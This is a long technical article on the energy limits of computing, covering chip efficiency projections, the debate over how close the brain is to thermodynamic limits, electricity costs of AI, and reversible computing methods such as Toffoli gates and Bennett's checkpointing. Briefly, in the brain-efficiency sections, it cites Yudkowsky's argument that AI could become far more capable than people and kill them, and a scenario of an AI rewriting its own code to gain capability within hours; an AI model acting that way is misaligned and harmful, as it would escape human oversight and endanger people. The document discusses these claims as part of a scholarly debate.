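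His warning has more support now. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi find in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* that energy per switch is improving more slowly than it used to, which they attribute mainly to physical limits and unwanted effects such as stray capacitance. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that progress in power consumption has "slowed to a crawl".

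More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* is more encouraging. It reports that IBM's new stacked transistors improve efficiency by 70% at the same speed. If that holds up in mass production, a single generation would achieve most of the doubling that the roadmap projects over 15 years. But this is IBM's own figure for its technology, and chips on sale often gain less than companies announce.

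### What gates leave out

Even if gates improve only twofold, whole computers can gain more. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, with Frontier, the fastest of 2022. Operations per joule rose about 41,600-fold. They attribute a factor of 200 to better transistors and a factor of 208 to better architecture, including how processors are laid out and share data.

Some improvement of that kind is still available. The H100 has about ten times as many transistors per operation as a bare multiplier needs. If engineers could eliminate this overhead and also achieve Frank and Edwards' factor of 10 in the gates, chips would become about 100 times as efficient, well within the range that Ho and colleagues give. A chip with no overhead could do little except multiply, so the real gain would be smaller. Even a 100-fold gain would fall well short of the 1,000-fold improvement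 that the U.S. Department of Energy (2024) has set as the goal of its programme Energy Efficiency Scaling for Two Decades.

| Estimate | Improvement left | What it measures | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE roadmap, 2022 edition | 2 times by 2037 | One logic gate | Mass-production technology and chip architecture |
| Frank and Edwards | About 10 times | One logic gate | Type of transistor, overhead per gate and chip architecture |
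| Ho and colleagues | About 200 times (40–1,000) | One arithmetic operation | Irreversible digital CMOS, with memory apart from logic |
| Davidson and colleagues | About 3 million times | One FP8 operation | Ten erasures per operation |

### Where the newest chips stand

NVIDIA gives specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2,500 watts per GPU. This power includes processors, networking and cooling, so dividing the data centre's peak speed by its total power gives the efficiency of the whole site. The power of the GPU alone is less certain. AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, an unofficial source, lists 1,800 to 2,300 watts.

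| Machine or limit | FP16 operations per joule | FP8 operations per joule | FP4 operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, chip only (2022) | 1.4 × 10¹² | – | – |
| Rubin, whole site (2026) | 1.6 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin, chip only (2026) | 1.7–2.2 × 10¹² | 0.8–1.0 × 10¹³ | 1.5–1.9 × 10¹³ |
| Limit, Ho and colleagues | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Limit, Davidson and colleagues | – | 3 × 10¹⁹ | – |

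At FP16, a Rubin GPU is at most 1.6 times as efficient as an H100 from four years earlier. Doubling every 2.7 years would have made it 2.8 times as efficient. NVIDIA designed Rubin mainly for number formats shorter than FP16, so the comparison understates the company's progress, but the slow gain at a fixed precision is closer to the roadmap than to the historical trend.

The distance to the limit depends on the number format. On these figures, a Rubin chip is 130 to 170 times below the limit of Ho and colleagues at FP16 and 240 to 310 times below it at FP4. If energy were proportional to the square of the number of bits, Rubin would be 16 times as fast at FP4 as at FP16 for the same power, but it is only about nine times as fast. One likely reason is that the energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, so shorter numbers save less on wires than on multipliers. The conversion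 by a factor of 16 is therefore one of the less certain steps in the headline figure of 207. All these figures use peak speeds.

### The limit in dollars

An efficiency limit also sets a minimum price for computation, because electricity costs money. Ho and colleagues use 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, about what industrial customers in the United States paid in 2023. At that price, a dollar buys 10 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10⁷ joules. Multiplying this by the number of operations per joule gives the most computation a dollar could buy if the chips were free.

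| Format | Operations per dollar at the limit | Shortfall from 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.1 × 10²² | 95 times |
| FP8 | 4.2 × 10²² | 24 times |
| FP4 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 6 times |

All three are below the 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar at which Cotra's forecast levels off. Her forecast counts 8-bit operations, and at that precision the shortfall is about 24-fold. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar would take an efficiency of 2.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J. If the uncertainty in the model of Ho and colleagues follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that conventional chips can ever be that efficient is about 1 in 40 at FP8 and 1 in 7 at FP4. Cotra's forecast therefore makes most sense if it includes a change of substrate or much cheaper electricity.

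The maximum number of operations per dollar is inversely proportional to the price of electricity. Halving the price to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would double it, but reaching 10²⁴ FP8 operations per dollar through cheaper electricity alone would require a price of about 0.4 cents. Cooling and networking lower the maximum because they add to the bill without doing any arithmetic.

For now, electricity adds only about a tenth to the price of an H100, so cheaper chips could reduce the price of computation several-fold before energy became the main expense. Energy could become the main expense sooner than this ratio suggests, because much of a chip's price is profit. Ho and colleagues note that the cost of electricity for AI chips is becoming comparable to the cost of manufacturing them. If competition drove chip prices down towards manufacturing cost, further progress would depend on energy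 efficiency.

The limit also allows far larger training runs than today's. Training an AI model with 10²⁸ FP16 operations, the low end of Cotra's estimates, would use about $200 million of electricity on H100s and about $1 million at the limit. Ho and colleagues calculate that the world's energy supply in 2021, about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, could power roughly 10³⁵ FP16 operations a year, some 10 billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. The 10⁴¹ operations in Cotra's estimate based on evolution would take about 700,000 years of that energy supply. For training runs above 10³⁵ operations, Ho and colleagues expect developers would need a radical change such as adiabatic computing.

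## Is the brain already near the limit for irreversible computing?

The human brain is also an irreversible computer. It runs on 10 to 20 watts, and its nerve cells use up the energy of every signal they send. People in AI began asking how far the brain is from the physical limit because the answer might affect how quickly machines could go from matching people to far surpassing them.

In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell describes two possibilities. If physics allows computers a million times more efficient than a brain, AI systems that design hardware might achieve that gain very quickly once hardware matches the brain. If brains are already close to the limit, matching one will use up most of the possible improvement, and a sudden leap beyond human ability becomes less likely.

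Cannell estimates that six orders of magnitude of improvement would take perhaps two decades at current rates, which seems too fast. Energy efficiency has recently doubled every 2.7 years. At that pace, a millionfold improvement would take about 54 years and a tenfold improvement about nine.

### Six orders of magnitude, or one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that AI could soon become far more capable than people and kill them. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows, because a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) through the membrane of each stretch of its fibres before it can send another fast signal. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that evolved much earlier, makes the cell's fuel and may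 be close to 100% efficient.

Cannell replies that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for an irreversible machine of its size. He accepts that reversible computers could eventually do much better, but doubts that they will ever be practical. So the two are partly arguing about different limits.

### How Cannell gets his figure

Cannell starts with the energy of one bit. He uses 0.1 electronvolts (eV) for an unreliable bit, which fails about one time in a hundred, and 1 eV for a reliable one. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

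He then treats a wire as a row of "tiles", each about a nanometre long, which is roughly the quantum wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Each tile takes the bit from its neighbour, passes it on and loses the bit's whole energy as heat. Moving a bit therefore uses 0.1 to 1 eV per nanometre, or about 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). This estimate fits real chips well, since their wires lose about 100 femtojoules per millimetre each time they charge and discharge.

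Cannell assumes that the average nerve fibre in the brain carries 10 bits a second. At that rate, all the fibres together would need about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. These figures imply roughly a million kilometres of fibre.

The other part of his estimate concerns synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell acts on another. Cannell compares a signal crossing a synapse to a multiplication in an artificial neural network, with the synapse's strength as the weight. The synapse is analog, so the number of charge carriers that cross it represents the result. That number varies randomly by roughly its square root. A synapse therefore needs about 256², or 65,536, carriers to tell apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number.

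Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 carriers at about 0.1 eV each, or 10,000 eV per multiplication. For the whole brain he gets 0.1 to 1 watt for roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second. Fibres and synapses together would need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. The brain uses 10 watts by his count, 5 to 50 times as much, so "about one order of magnitude" is a fair summary if both estimates hold.

A smaller brain would have shorter fibres and lose less energy in them. Cannell argues that heat rules this out, because a brain with a tenth of the radius and the same power would reach about 1,180 K. But that calculation assumes the brain sheds its heat by radiation, whereas blood carries it away. It also keeps the power constant, even though shorter fibres lose less energy in his model. The brain's present size is therefore a weak reason to exclude more efficient designs.

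### Do wires lose energy by the nanometre?

The tile model drew the heaviest criticism. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a blog post replying to Cannell, points out that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. For example, a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), by the physicist Steven Byrnes, one of the four winners, considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Neighbouring tiles of the wire never hold different bits, and no tile has to erase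 an old bit to make room for a new one, so Landauer's principle gives no loss per nanometre.

Byrnes attributes the real loss to ordinary CV² charging. Transistors need about half a volt to switch reliably, and chips use the same voltage on their wires. With his inputs, the loss comes to roughly 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. He thinks the match with Cannell's figure is a coincidence.

Byrnes estimates that a wire on its own could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. At that voltage, the CV² loss would fall by nearly six orders of magnitude. To use such a signal, a chip would need either a microscopic voltage converter in front of every transistor or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Laboratories have built prototypes of some of these devices, but Byrnes doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

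The saving would be smaller on short wires. Byrnes concedes that each bit might need up to about 20 kT, however short the wire. The average switching transistor on an H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire, which loses nearly 6,000 kT at 100 femtojoules per millimetre. A minimum of 20 kT would therefore limit the improvement on such wires to about 300-fold, rather than a million-fold.

Another winner, who posts as spxtr, calculated the loss in a real coaxial cable (reprinted in Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023, *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*). If a transmitter feeds 1 watt into 100 metres of the cable, about 0.9 watts turns into heat, and the cable can carry at most 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times below the low end of Cannell's range. The cable is far too thick for a chip and the calculation assumes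 perfect coding, but the conductor is ordinary metal, so metal wires have no fixed minimum loss per nanometre.

Cannell had allowed for light and superconductors from the start. He answers that optical parts are too bulky for the short connections on a chip, since light has about 1,000 times the wavelength of the electrons, and that superconducting wires are even less practical. This is a reasonable reply about light, but it doesn't answer Byrnes, who proposes ordinary wires run at low voltage. Those wires would still lose all their signal energy and would be part of an irreversible machine, which Cannell's limit is supposed to cover.

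Gietelink Oldenziel had sympathised with Cannell's view and once gave a talk on it. After the contest he wrote that the tile model "seems likely invalid", though he called himself a layman and had awarded the prizes for advancing the debate, not for being right. The model does fail as a law of physics, but the figure of 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre still describes the wires in today's chips well. It will stay roughly right as long as the switches need about half a volt.

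### Does a synapse need 100,000 carriers?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* also objects to the estimate for synapses. A computer does not have to multiply in analog form, and a digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers needs to erase at most 16 bits. Erasing 16 bits at 0.02 eV each takes 0.32 eV, about 30,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

Cannell calls this objection nonsense because it ignores both the energy of a reliable bit and the circuit that does the multiplying. He is right for irreversible machines. Like the estimate by Davidson and colleagues, the objection leaves out the intermediate bits that an irreversible multiplier has to erase. Ho and colleagues calculated a limit for irreversible chips that works out to about 5,200 eV per 8-bit operation, about half of Cannell's 10,000 eV. Their method has little in common with his, so the rough agreement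 is decent support for his figure.

It's less clear that a synapse needs 8 bits. In the *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* thread, Yudkowsky asked how a brain that uses some 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules to pass on one signal could be near the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse also stores a weight, multiplies the signal by it, adjusts the weight during learning and amplifies the result. He chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well.

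Yet the average synapse holds about 5 bits in the measurements Cannell cites from the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The number of carriers grows with the square of the number of levels, so 5 bits needs only about 1,000 carriers, 1/64 as many as 8 bits needs. Cannell correctly points out that the most precise synapses account for most of the average energy, but the estimate then depends on how common those synapses are. If a tenth of synapses had 8 bits and the rest had 5, the minimum energy would be about a ninth of his figure.

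The brain might do far more multiplications than a task requires, even if each one were efficient. When someone takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head, their brain uses about 1,000 joules, while an H100 uses less than a trillionth of a joule per multiplication. Mental arithmetic is an unfair test because brains didn't evolve for it, and nobody knows how much of the brain's work is unnecessary in the tasks it does well.

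The table sets Cannell's count of operations beside the chip figures. It treats each multiplication and its addition as two operations.

| Machine or limit | 8-bit operations per joule |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin, chip only, at peak speed | 0.8–1.0 × 10¹³ |
| Brain, at Cannell's 10 watts | 2 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Limit for irreversible chips, Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |

On these figures the brain is 6 to 60 times below the limit for irreversible chips. The comparison somewhat understates the brain's efficiency, because its 10 watts also power memory, learning and cell maintenance, while the chip limit covers only arithmetic. At 4 bits the gap would be about four times as wide. Cannell's conclusion is therefore roughly right, or optimistic by an order of magnitude, for machines with switches like today's, even though his argument about wires is wrong. Yudkowsky's six orders of magnitude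 may well be possible too, but would require largely reversible arithmetic, much lower voltages or some other departure from present designs.

Some of the disagreement was about wording. Cannell often wrote that the brain is near "thermodynamic" limits when he meant the limits of conventional machines, and he agreed to add that qualifier after a commenter complained.

### The limit as an upper bound

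Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 Open Philanthropy report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, uses Landauer's principle much more safely. Carlsmith asks only how many bits the brain could erase with the power it has, whereas Cannell needs to know the least energy that the brain's work could take, which requires knowing what that work is.

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by the Landauer limit at body temperature gives about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most 7 × 10²¹ operations a second, and a computer that fast should be able to match the brain. This bound holds no matter how inefficient the brain is, but it is very loose, since it equals the peak speed of about 7 million H100s and is roughly 10 million times the top of Cannell's range.

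Carlsmith put the argument to several physicists, rounding the bound up to 10²². Jess Riedel of NTT Research was very convinced of the limit on erasures, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). He found the step from erasures to FLOP very reasonable, provided that a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation without much extra work. He expected the true number to be much lower, partly because most of what happens in a brain, such as cell upkeep, produces heat without computing anything.

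Jared Kaplan, then at Johns Hopkins University, thought the true number was many orders of magnitude lower. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020*, he compares the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. He still saw some use for it in answering people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

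The assumption of one erasure per operation would fail if the brain computed reversibly. Kaplan considered that very unlikely, because nerve cells rely on diffusion and make their signals large enough to stand out from noise, and both processes create waste heat.

David Wolpert, who was more cautious about the physics, told Open Philanthropy that the calculation was a legitimate first pass but that a rigorous version would be a large research project. Landauer's principle concerns drops in entropy, but a working brain constantly takes in new information while its total entropy hardly changes. He also warned that copying the brain's chemistry in detail could take far more computation than matching its abilities.

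Riedel and Wolpert doubted that the brain is anywhere near the Landauer limit. Wolpert had found that ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, come within about a factor of 100 of it, but he expected nerve cells to be much further away. Their doubts don't contradict Cannell's narrower claim, because a reliable irreversible machine has to stay well above the Landauer limit.

### Can an inefficient machine compete?

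Even if Cannell is right that chips can never be much more efficient than a brain, an AI system could be far less efficient than a person and still be cheaper to run, because electricity costs so little compared with labour. Byrnes made this point in the prize thread. The table applies it to a 20-watt brain, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Energy use compared with a brain | Power | Electricity per hour |
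|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 watts | 0.2 cents |
| 100 times | 2 kilowatts | 20 cents |
| 1,000 times | 20 kilowatts | $2 |
| 10,000 times | 200 kilowatts | $20 |
| 1 million times | 20 megawatts | $2,000 |

A machine with the abilities of a person could use about 3,600 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost more than a worker paid the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. It would also need chips, but the price of an H100, spread over five years, adds only about 70 cents an hour.

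Cannell doesn't dispute this. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, he estimates that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 human-level agents on about a megawatt, if anyone knew the right algorithms. Each agent would use about a kilowatt, which is 100 times the power of a brain and costs about 10 cents an hour. He also argues that the GPUs would run 1,000 copies at human speed rather than one copy 1,000 times as fast, because a 2021 GPU could do the arithmetic of a brain-sized network at the speed of a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it.

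Cannell mainly argues against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days, on the hardware it already has. A limit on hardware can't rule that out, because better software can do more with the same number of operations. Cannell argues that evolution refined the brain's software along with its hardware, and so left little room to improve the software. He admits that this argument is softer and less quantitative. It also fits poorly with recent progress in AI algorithms, whose efficiency has been growing about threefold a year.

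Developers can also buy more chips. When a commenter raised this in 2023, Cannell replied that NVIDIA didn't yet make a million high-end GPUs a year. In the last quarter of 2025 alone, the company shipped the equivalent of about 3 million H100s.

Energy efficiency matters more when there are many machines. Cannell calculates that the world's entire power production, which he puts at just under 5 trillion watts, could run 250 million AI systems at 20 kilowatts each. At the brain's efficiency, the same power would run 250 billion. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026) describes the electricity use of AI facilities as already vast and still growing. Efficiency also matters more for robots, because a robot that carries its own battery can't draw 20 kilowatts for long.

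The brain may have a larger energy advantage in learning than in arithmetic. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) says that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems. In 30 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, which costs around $530 as electricity. Training GPT-4, at roughly 10²⁵ operations, would take nearly 400 times as much energy even on H100s at peak efficiency, and more in practice. But developers can copy a trained model freely, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

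## How can a computer avoid erasing information?

An AND gate loses information because its one output doesn't always determine its two inputs. A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and no two combinations of inputs give the same outputs, so anyone who has the outputs can work out the inputs. A computer made of such gates can run any program. But it can't overwrite its intermediate results, and clearing them without erasing information takes extra time, memory or both.

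### An AND gate that keeps its inputs

The Toffoli gate has three inputs. The first two pass through unchanged, and the third flips if the first two are both 1. If the third input is 0, the third output is the AND of the first two.

| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The Toffoli gate flips its third bit only when the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 1, the gate turns 1, 1, 1 into 1, 1, 0 and leaves the other three combinations unchanged. Each of the eight possible inputs has a different output. Running the gate a second time restores the original input, so the gate is its own inverse.

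The Toffoli gate works as a NOT gate when its first two inputs are fixed at 1. AND and NOT are enough to build any digital circuit, so Toffoli gates alone are enough too, given a supply of bits already set to 0 or 1. Another reversible gate, the Fredkin gate, swaps two bits if a third bit is 1, so it never changes the number of 1s. This fits the approach of *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982), which models computing on physical laws that conserve quantities such as energy. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), circuits made of these gates are larger than ordinary ones only by a constant factor.

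The drawback is that intermediate results accumulate. Suppose a circuit has to find the AND of four bits, a, b, c and d. One Toffoli gate puts a AND b into a blank bit p, another puts c AND d into q, and a third puts p AND q into r. The answer is in r, but p and q still hold intermediate results. Resetting them to 0 directly would erase information. But a, b, c and d are still there, so the circuit can run the first two gates again, which turns p and q back to 0. The calculation takes five gates instead of three and leaves only the inputs and the answer.

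### Compute, copy, run backwards

Landauer had considered a machine that saves everything it would otherwise throw away. He concluded that this only postpones the problem, because the memory fills up and the machine has to erase it before using it again. Bennett, in *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), found a way out that works for every program. (The French mathematician Yves Lecerf had published a similar idea ten years earlier.)

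Bennett's machine first runs the program forwards and records each step in a history, in enough detail to undo it. It then copies the answer into blank memory. Finally, it runs the program backwards, using up the history record by record until the history's memory is blank again. This also undoes the original answer but leaves the copy, so the machine ends up holding only the input and the answer.

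A computer can clear its history without erasing information because the input and the program determine every record in it. The machine can therefore remove the records by running in reverse the steps that wrote them. Copying is reversible for a similar reason, since subtracting the original from an identical copy leaves zero.

Running forwards and then backwards takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computation. The history contains one record per step, so a program of a million steps needs room for a million records, even if it normally uses very little memory.

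Bennett reduced the storage needed for the history by dividing the program into segments and clearing each segment's history before starting the next. The machine keeps a snapshot of its memory at the end of each segment, and clears the snapshots at the end by running everything backwards again. For a program of v steps with a snapshot of size s, the minimum storage is 2√(vs). With a million steps and a snapshot of 100 symbols, that is 20,000 symbols instead of a million, but the running time doubles again.

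The machine normally has to keep its input as well. If another program can calculate the input from the answer, a longer version of Bennett's method clears the input too. Lossless file compression is an example, because the decompression program recovers the original file.

### Checkpoints

In 1989 Bennett published a scheme that needs far less memory. Li and Vitányi, in *Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation*, analyse it as a game with pebbles. The program is a path divided into segments, and a pebble at the end of a segment stands for a checkpoint, a complete snapshot of the machine at that moment. The player can place or remove a pebble only if the point just before it has one, because the machine needs the earlier checkpoint both to calculate the next one and to recalculate it later to cancel it.

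With two segments, the machine calculates checkpoint 1 from the input and checkpoint 2 from checkpoint 1. It then runs the first segment again to clear checkpoint 1. That makes three segment runs. With four segments, it treats each pair as one long segment, so each of the three runs becomes three shorter ones, nine in all. In general, 2ⁿ segments take 3ⁿ segment runs and about n + 1 checkpoints. For n = 10, 1,024 segments become 59,049 segment runs, about 58 times the work. (Each run must also clear its own short history by the 1973 method, which doubles the number of steps again.)

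The machine can also divide the path into more than two parts at each level. Li and Vitányi give the general rule that kⁿ segments take (2k − 1)ⁿ runs and n(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. The table applies this rule to the same 1,024 segments.

| Parts at each level (k) | Levels (n) | Segment runs | Compared with an ordinary computer | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 2,047 | 2 times | 1,024 |
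| 32 | 2 | 3,969 | 4 times | 63 |
| 4 | 5 | 16,807 | 16 times | 16 |
| 2 | 10 | 59,049 | 58 times | 11 |

The second row looks like the best choice for most purposes, since it needs a sixteenth of the checkpoints in the first row for about twice the work. Li and Vitányi proved that no strategy in this game can get past 2ⁿ − 1 segments with n checkpoints, so ten are too few for 1,024 segments.

A machine can use less memory if it erases a little information. By Li and Vitányi's formula, it needs one fewer checkpoint if it erases seven checkpoints' worth of bits, and two fewer if it erases fifteen.

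### Working without a history

In 1997, Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp introduced a method that uses hardly any extra memory. Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi explain how it works in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* (2001). Each state of an ordinary program leads to exactly one next state, but several states may lead to the same next one, so the states form a tree. The reversible machine walks around the whole tree in a fixed order, a little like someone following the wall of a maze with one hand. Each move has a definite inverse, so the machine doesn't need to record which branch the program came from.

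The walk can take exponentially long. If every state had two possible predecessors, the tree leading back 100 steps could contain about 10³⁰ states.

Buhrman and colleagues combined the two methods, using Bennett's checkpoints and crossing the gaps between them with the tree walk. Each extra checkpoint halves the gaps, and the time needed to cross a gap grows exponentially with its length. The combination gives a continuous range of options between the two methods, but most of them are impractical because the gaps are too long. For example, a billion-step program with ten levels of checkpoints would still have gaps of about a million steps.

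Buhrman and colleagues said the main open problem was whether a better method could keep both time and memory close to those of the original program. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) shows that reversible machines can't always match irreversible ones in both time and memory when the machines can consult a suitable "oracle", an imaginary black box that answers questions instantly. This is a reason to doubt that such a method exists, but it doesn't settle the question for machines without an oracle.

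### Counting erasures

General methods like Bennett's treat every program the same way. An algorithm designed to limit erasure can often do better, especially if it is allowed to erase a few bits. Demaine and colleagues therefore count erased bits as a third resource, alongside time and memory.

Adding one number to another erases nothing in their model, because subtraction undoes it. Copying a number into blank memory also erases nothing, and neither does writing the result of an AND there while keeping both inputs. Overwriting a number counts as erasing all of its bits. At the end, a program must return the machine to its starting state, apart from a copy of the output, so it can't lower its count of erased bits by leaving extra data in memory. Programmers can also use two special commands. "Log" saves whatever a stretch of code would otherwise erase, and "unroll" runs that stretch backwards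 to clear the log.

One example algorithm finds the shortest route between every pair of V towns. It repeatedly combines a V-by-V table of distances with itself, in a calculation laid out like matrix multiplication. For each pair of towns, it tries all V possible stopovers and keeps the shortest total distance.

| Version | Memory, in numbers | Numbers erased | Memory for 1,000 towns | Erased for 1,000 towns |
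|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | V² | V³ log₂ V | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Fully reversible | V² log₂ V | 0 | 10 million | 0 |
| Partly reversible | V² | V² log₂ V | 1 million | 10 million |

All three versions take about V³ log₂ V steps, and the table leaves out constant factors. The partly reversible version logs the comparisons for one pair of towns, saves the result and unrolls the log before starting the next pair, so it erases one number per pair in each round instead of V.

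Some algorithms are easier to make reversible than others. Searching a network outwards from one point can be fully reversible with no more than a constant factor of extra time and memory. Making the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest routes between all pairs of points, fully reversible raises its memory use from V² to V³, where V is the number of points. For a network of 1,000 towns, that is a thousandfold increase.

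Running these algorithms on today's chips would save no energy, because CMOS circuits lose their signal energy whether or not a program erases anything. The savings would appear only on hardware that recovers that energy.

### One layer of a neural network

Demaine and colleagues suggest machine learning as a promising target, partly because it often involves far more computation than stored data, but they don't analyse it. Their approach carries over quite easily to the multiply-and-add operation central to neural networks. For example, a layer with weights 3 and 2 and inputs 4 and 5 has to calculate 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22. An ordinary chip might write the first product into a register, add it to a running sum and then write the second product over the first, while a reversible machine clears the register before writing the second product.

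| Step | Register | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Add 3 × 4 to the register | 12 | 0 |
| Add the register to the sum | 12 | 12 |
| Subtract 3 × 4 from the register | 0 | 12 |
| Add 2 × 5 to the register | 10 | 12 |
| Add the register to the sum | 10 | 22 |
| Subtract 2 × 5 from the register | 0 | 22 |

Every step has an inverse, so the machine erases nothing, but it does four multiplications instead of two. Each multiplication also produces partial products and carries, which the machine has to clear in the same way.

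A reversible machine must keep every bit of a running sum. The product of two 8-bit numbers can take up 16 bits, and a sum of 1,024 such products can take up 26. Floating-point hardware usually rounds the sum as it adds, which loses information, so a reversible machine would have to either store the sum as a wide whole number or save what it rounds off.

A layer normally ends by shortening each sum to 8 bits and applying a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Both steps lose information. Instead of overwriting the sum, the machine can write the result into blank memory and then clear the sum by running its calculation backwards. This requires the weights and inputs, so the machine has to keep them until the layer is finished. It can clear the layer's other intermediate values the same way.

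That leaves the layer's outputs, which the machine can erase once the next layer has used them. In the earlier example layer with 1,024 inputs, each 8-bit output takes 1,024 multiplications, so the machine would erase one bit for every 128 multiplications, or every 256 operations. Davidson and colleagues assumed ten erased bits per operation, about 2,600 times as many. Even if each erased bit released 42 kT of heat, the middle of the range that Ho and colleagues use for switching one transistor, erasing the outputs would add only about a third of a kT per multiplication. *Reversible Computing* (Toffoli, 1980) makes the general point that when a reversible circuit is connected to ordinary ones, its unavoidable energy loss depends on its number of input and output lines, not on its number of gates.

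To avoid erasing the outputs as well, the machine could keep them all, copy the final answer and run the network backwards. Each layer then corresponds to one of Bennett's segments. A network of 64 equal layers would take about twice as many layer runs if the machine kept every layer's outputs, or about 11 times as many if it kept only seven sets at once. Erasing one bit per 128 multiplications seems much better than doing these extra runs.

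### Reversible layers on ordinary chips

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "reversible" for a kind of network layer that saves memory during training. Backpropagation works through the layers from last to first and needs the outputs of each one, so a chip normally stores them all. A reversible layer lets the chip recalculate them instead. It splits its input into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

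y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small networks of the usual kind. The chip can recover the input by subtracting in the opposite order:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)
x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

F and G don't have to be reversible themselves. For example, both could square their input, which loses its sign. Then x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −3 give y₁ = 5 + (−3)² = 14 and y₂ = −3 + 14² = 193. Subtracting 14² from 193 gives back −3, and subtracting (−3)² from 14 gives back 5.

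A chip that trains a network of such layers needs to store only the last layer's outputs, however many layers there are. But it has to calculate F and G again as it works backward through the layers, and rounding makes the recovered values slightly inexact. The chip itself is still irreversible, and the repeated arithmetic uses extra energy.

These layers would suit reversible hardware, though. A reversible machine could compute F(x₂), add it to x₁ and then uncompute it, leaving no old outputs to store or erase. This would double the work of computing F and G, but memory use would not grow with the number of layers. Reversible hardware doesn't require such layers, and developers would still have to check that a network built from them performed its task well enough.

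### How little heat, and how fast?

Bennett's method, a theorem about logic, shows that no computation has to erase its intermediate results, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum heat for a logical step.

Bennett imagined a computer made of molecules to show that a physical machine could compute while releasing almost no heat. Each logical step is a chemical reaction that can run in either direction. With no driving force, the computer wanders back and forth at random and needs about v² moves to get through v steps. A small push of ε per step, less than kT, makes it drift forwards at ε/kT of the reaction's full speed. With a push of 0.01 kT per step, a million-step program would run at 1% of full speed and release about 10,000 kT. An irreversible machine that erased one random bit per step would release at least 690,000 kT for the same number of steps. Halving the push would halve both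 the heat and the speed, and in the model this can be repeated indefinitely.

Bennett called this part of his paper brief and non-rigorous. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out the relationship between heat and speed more rigorously, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

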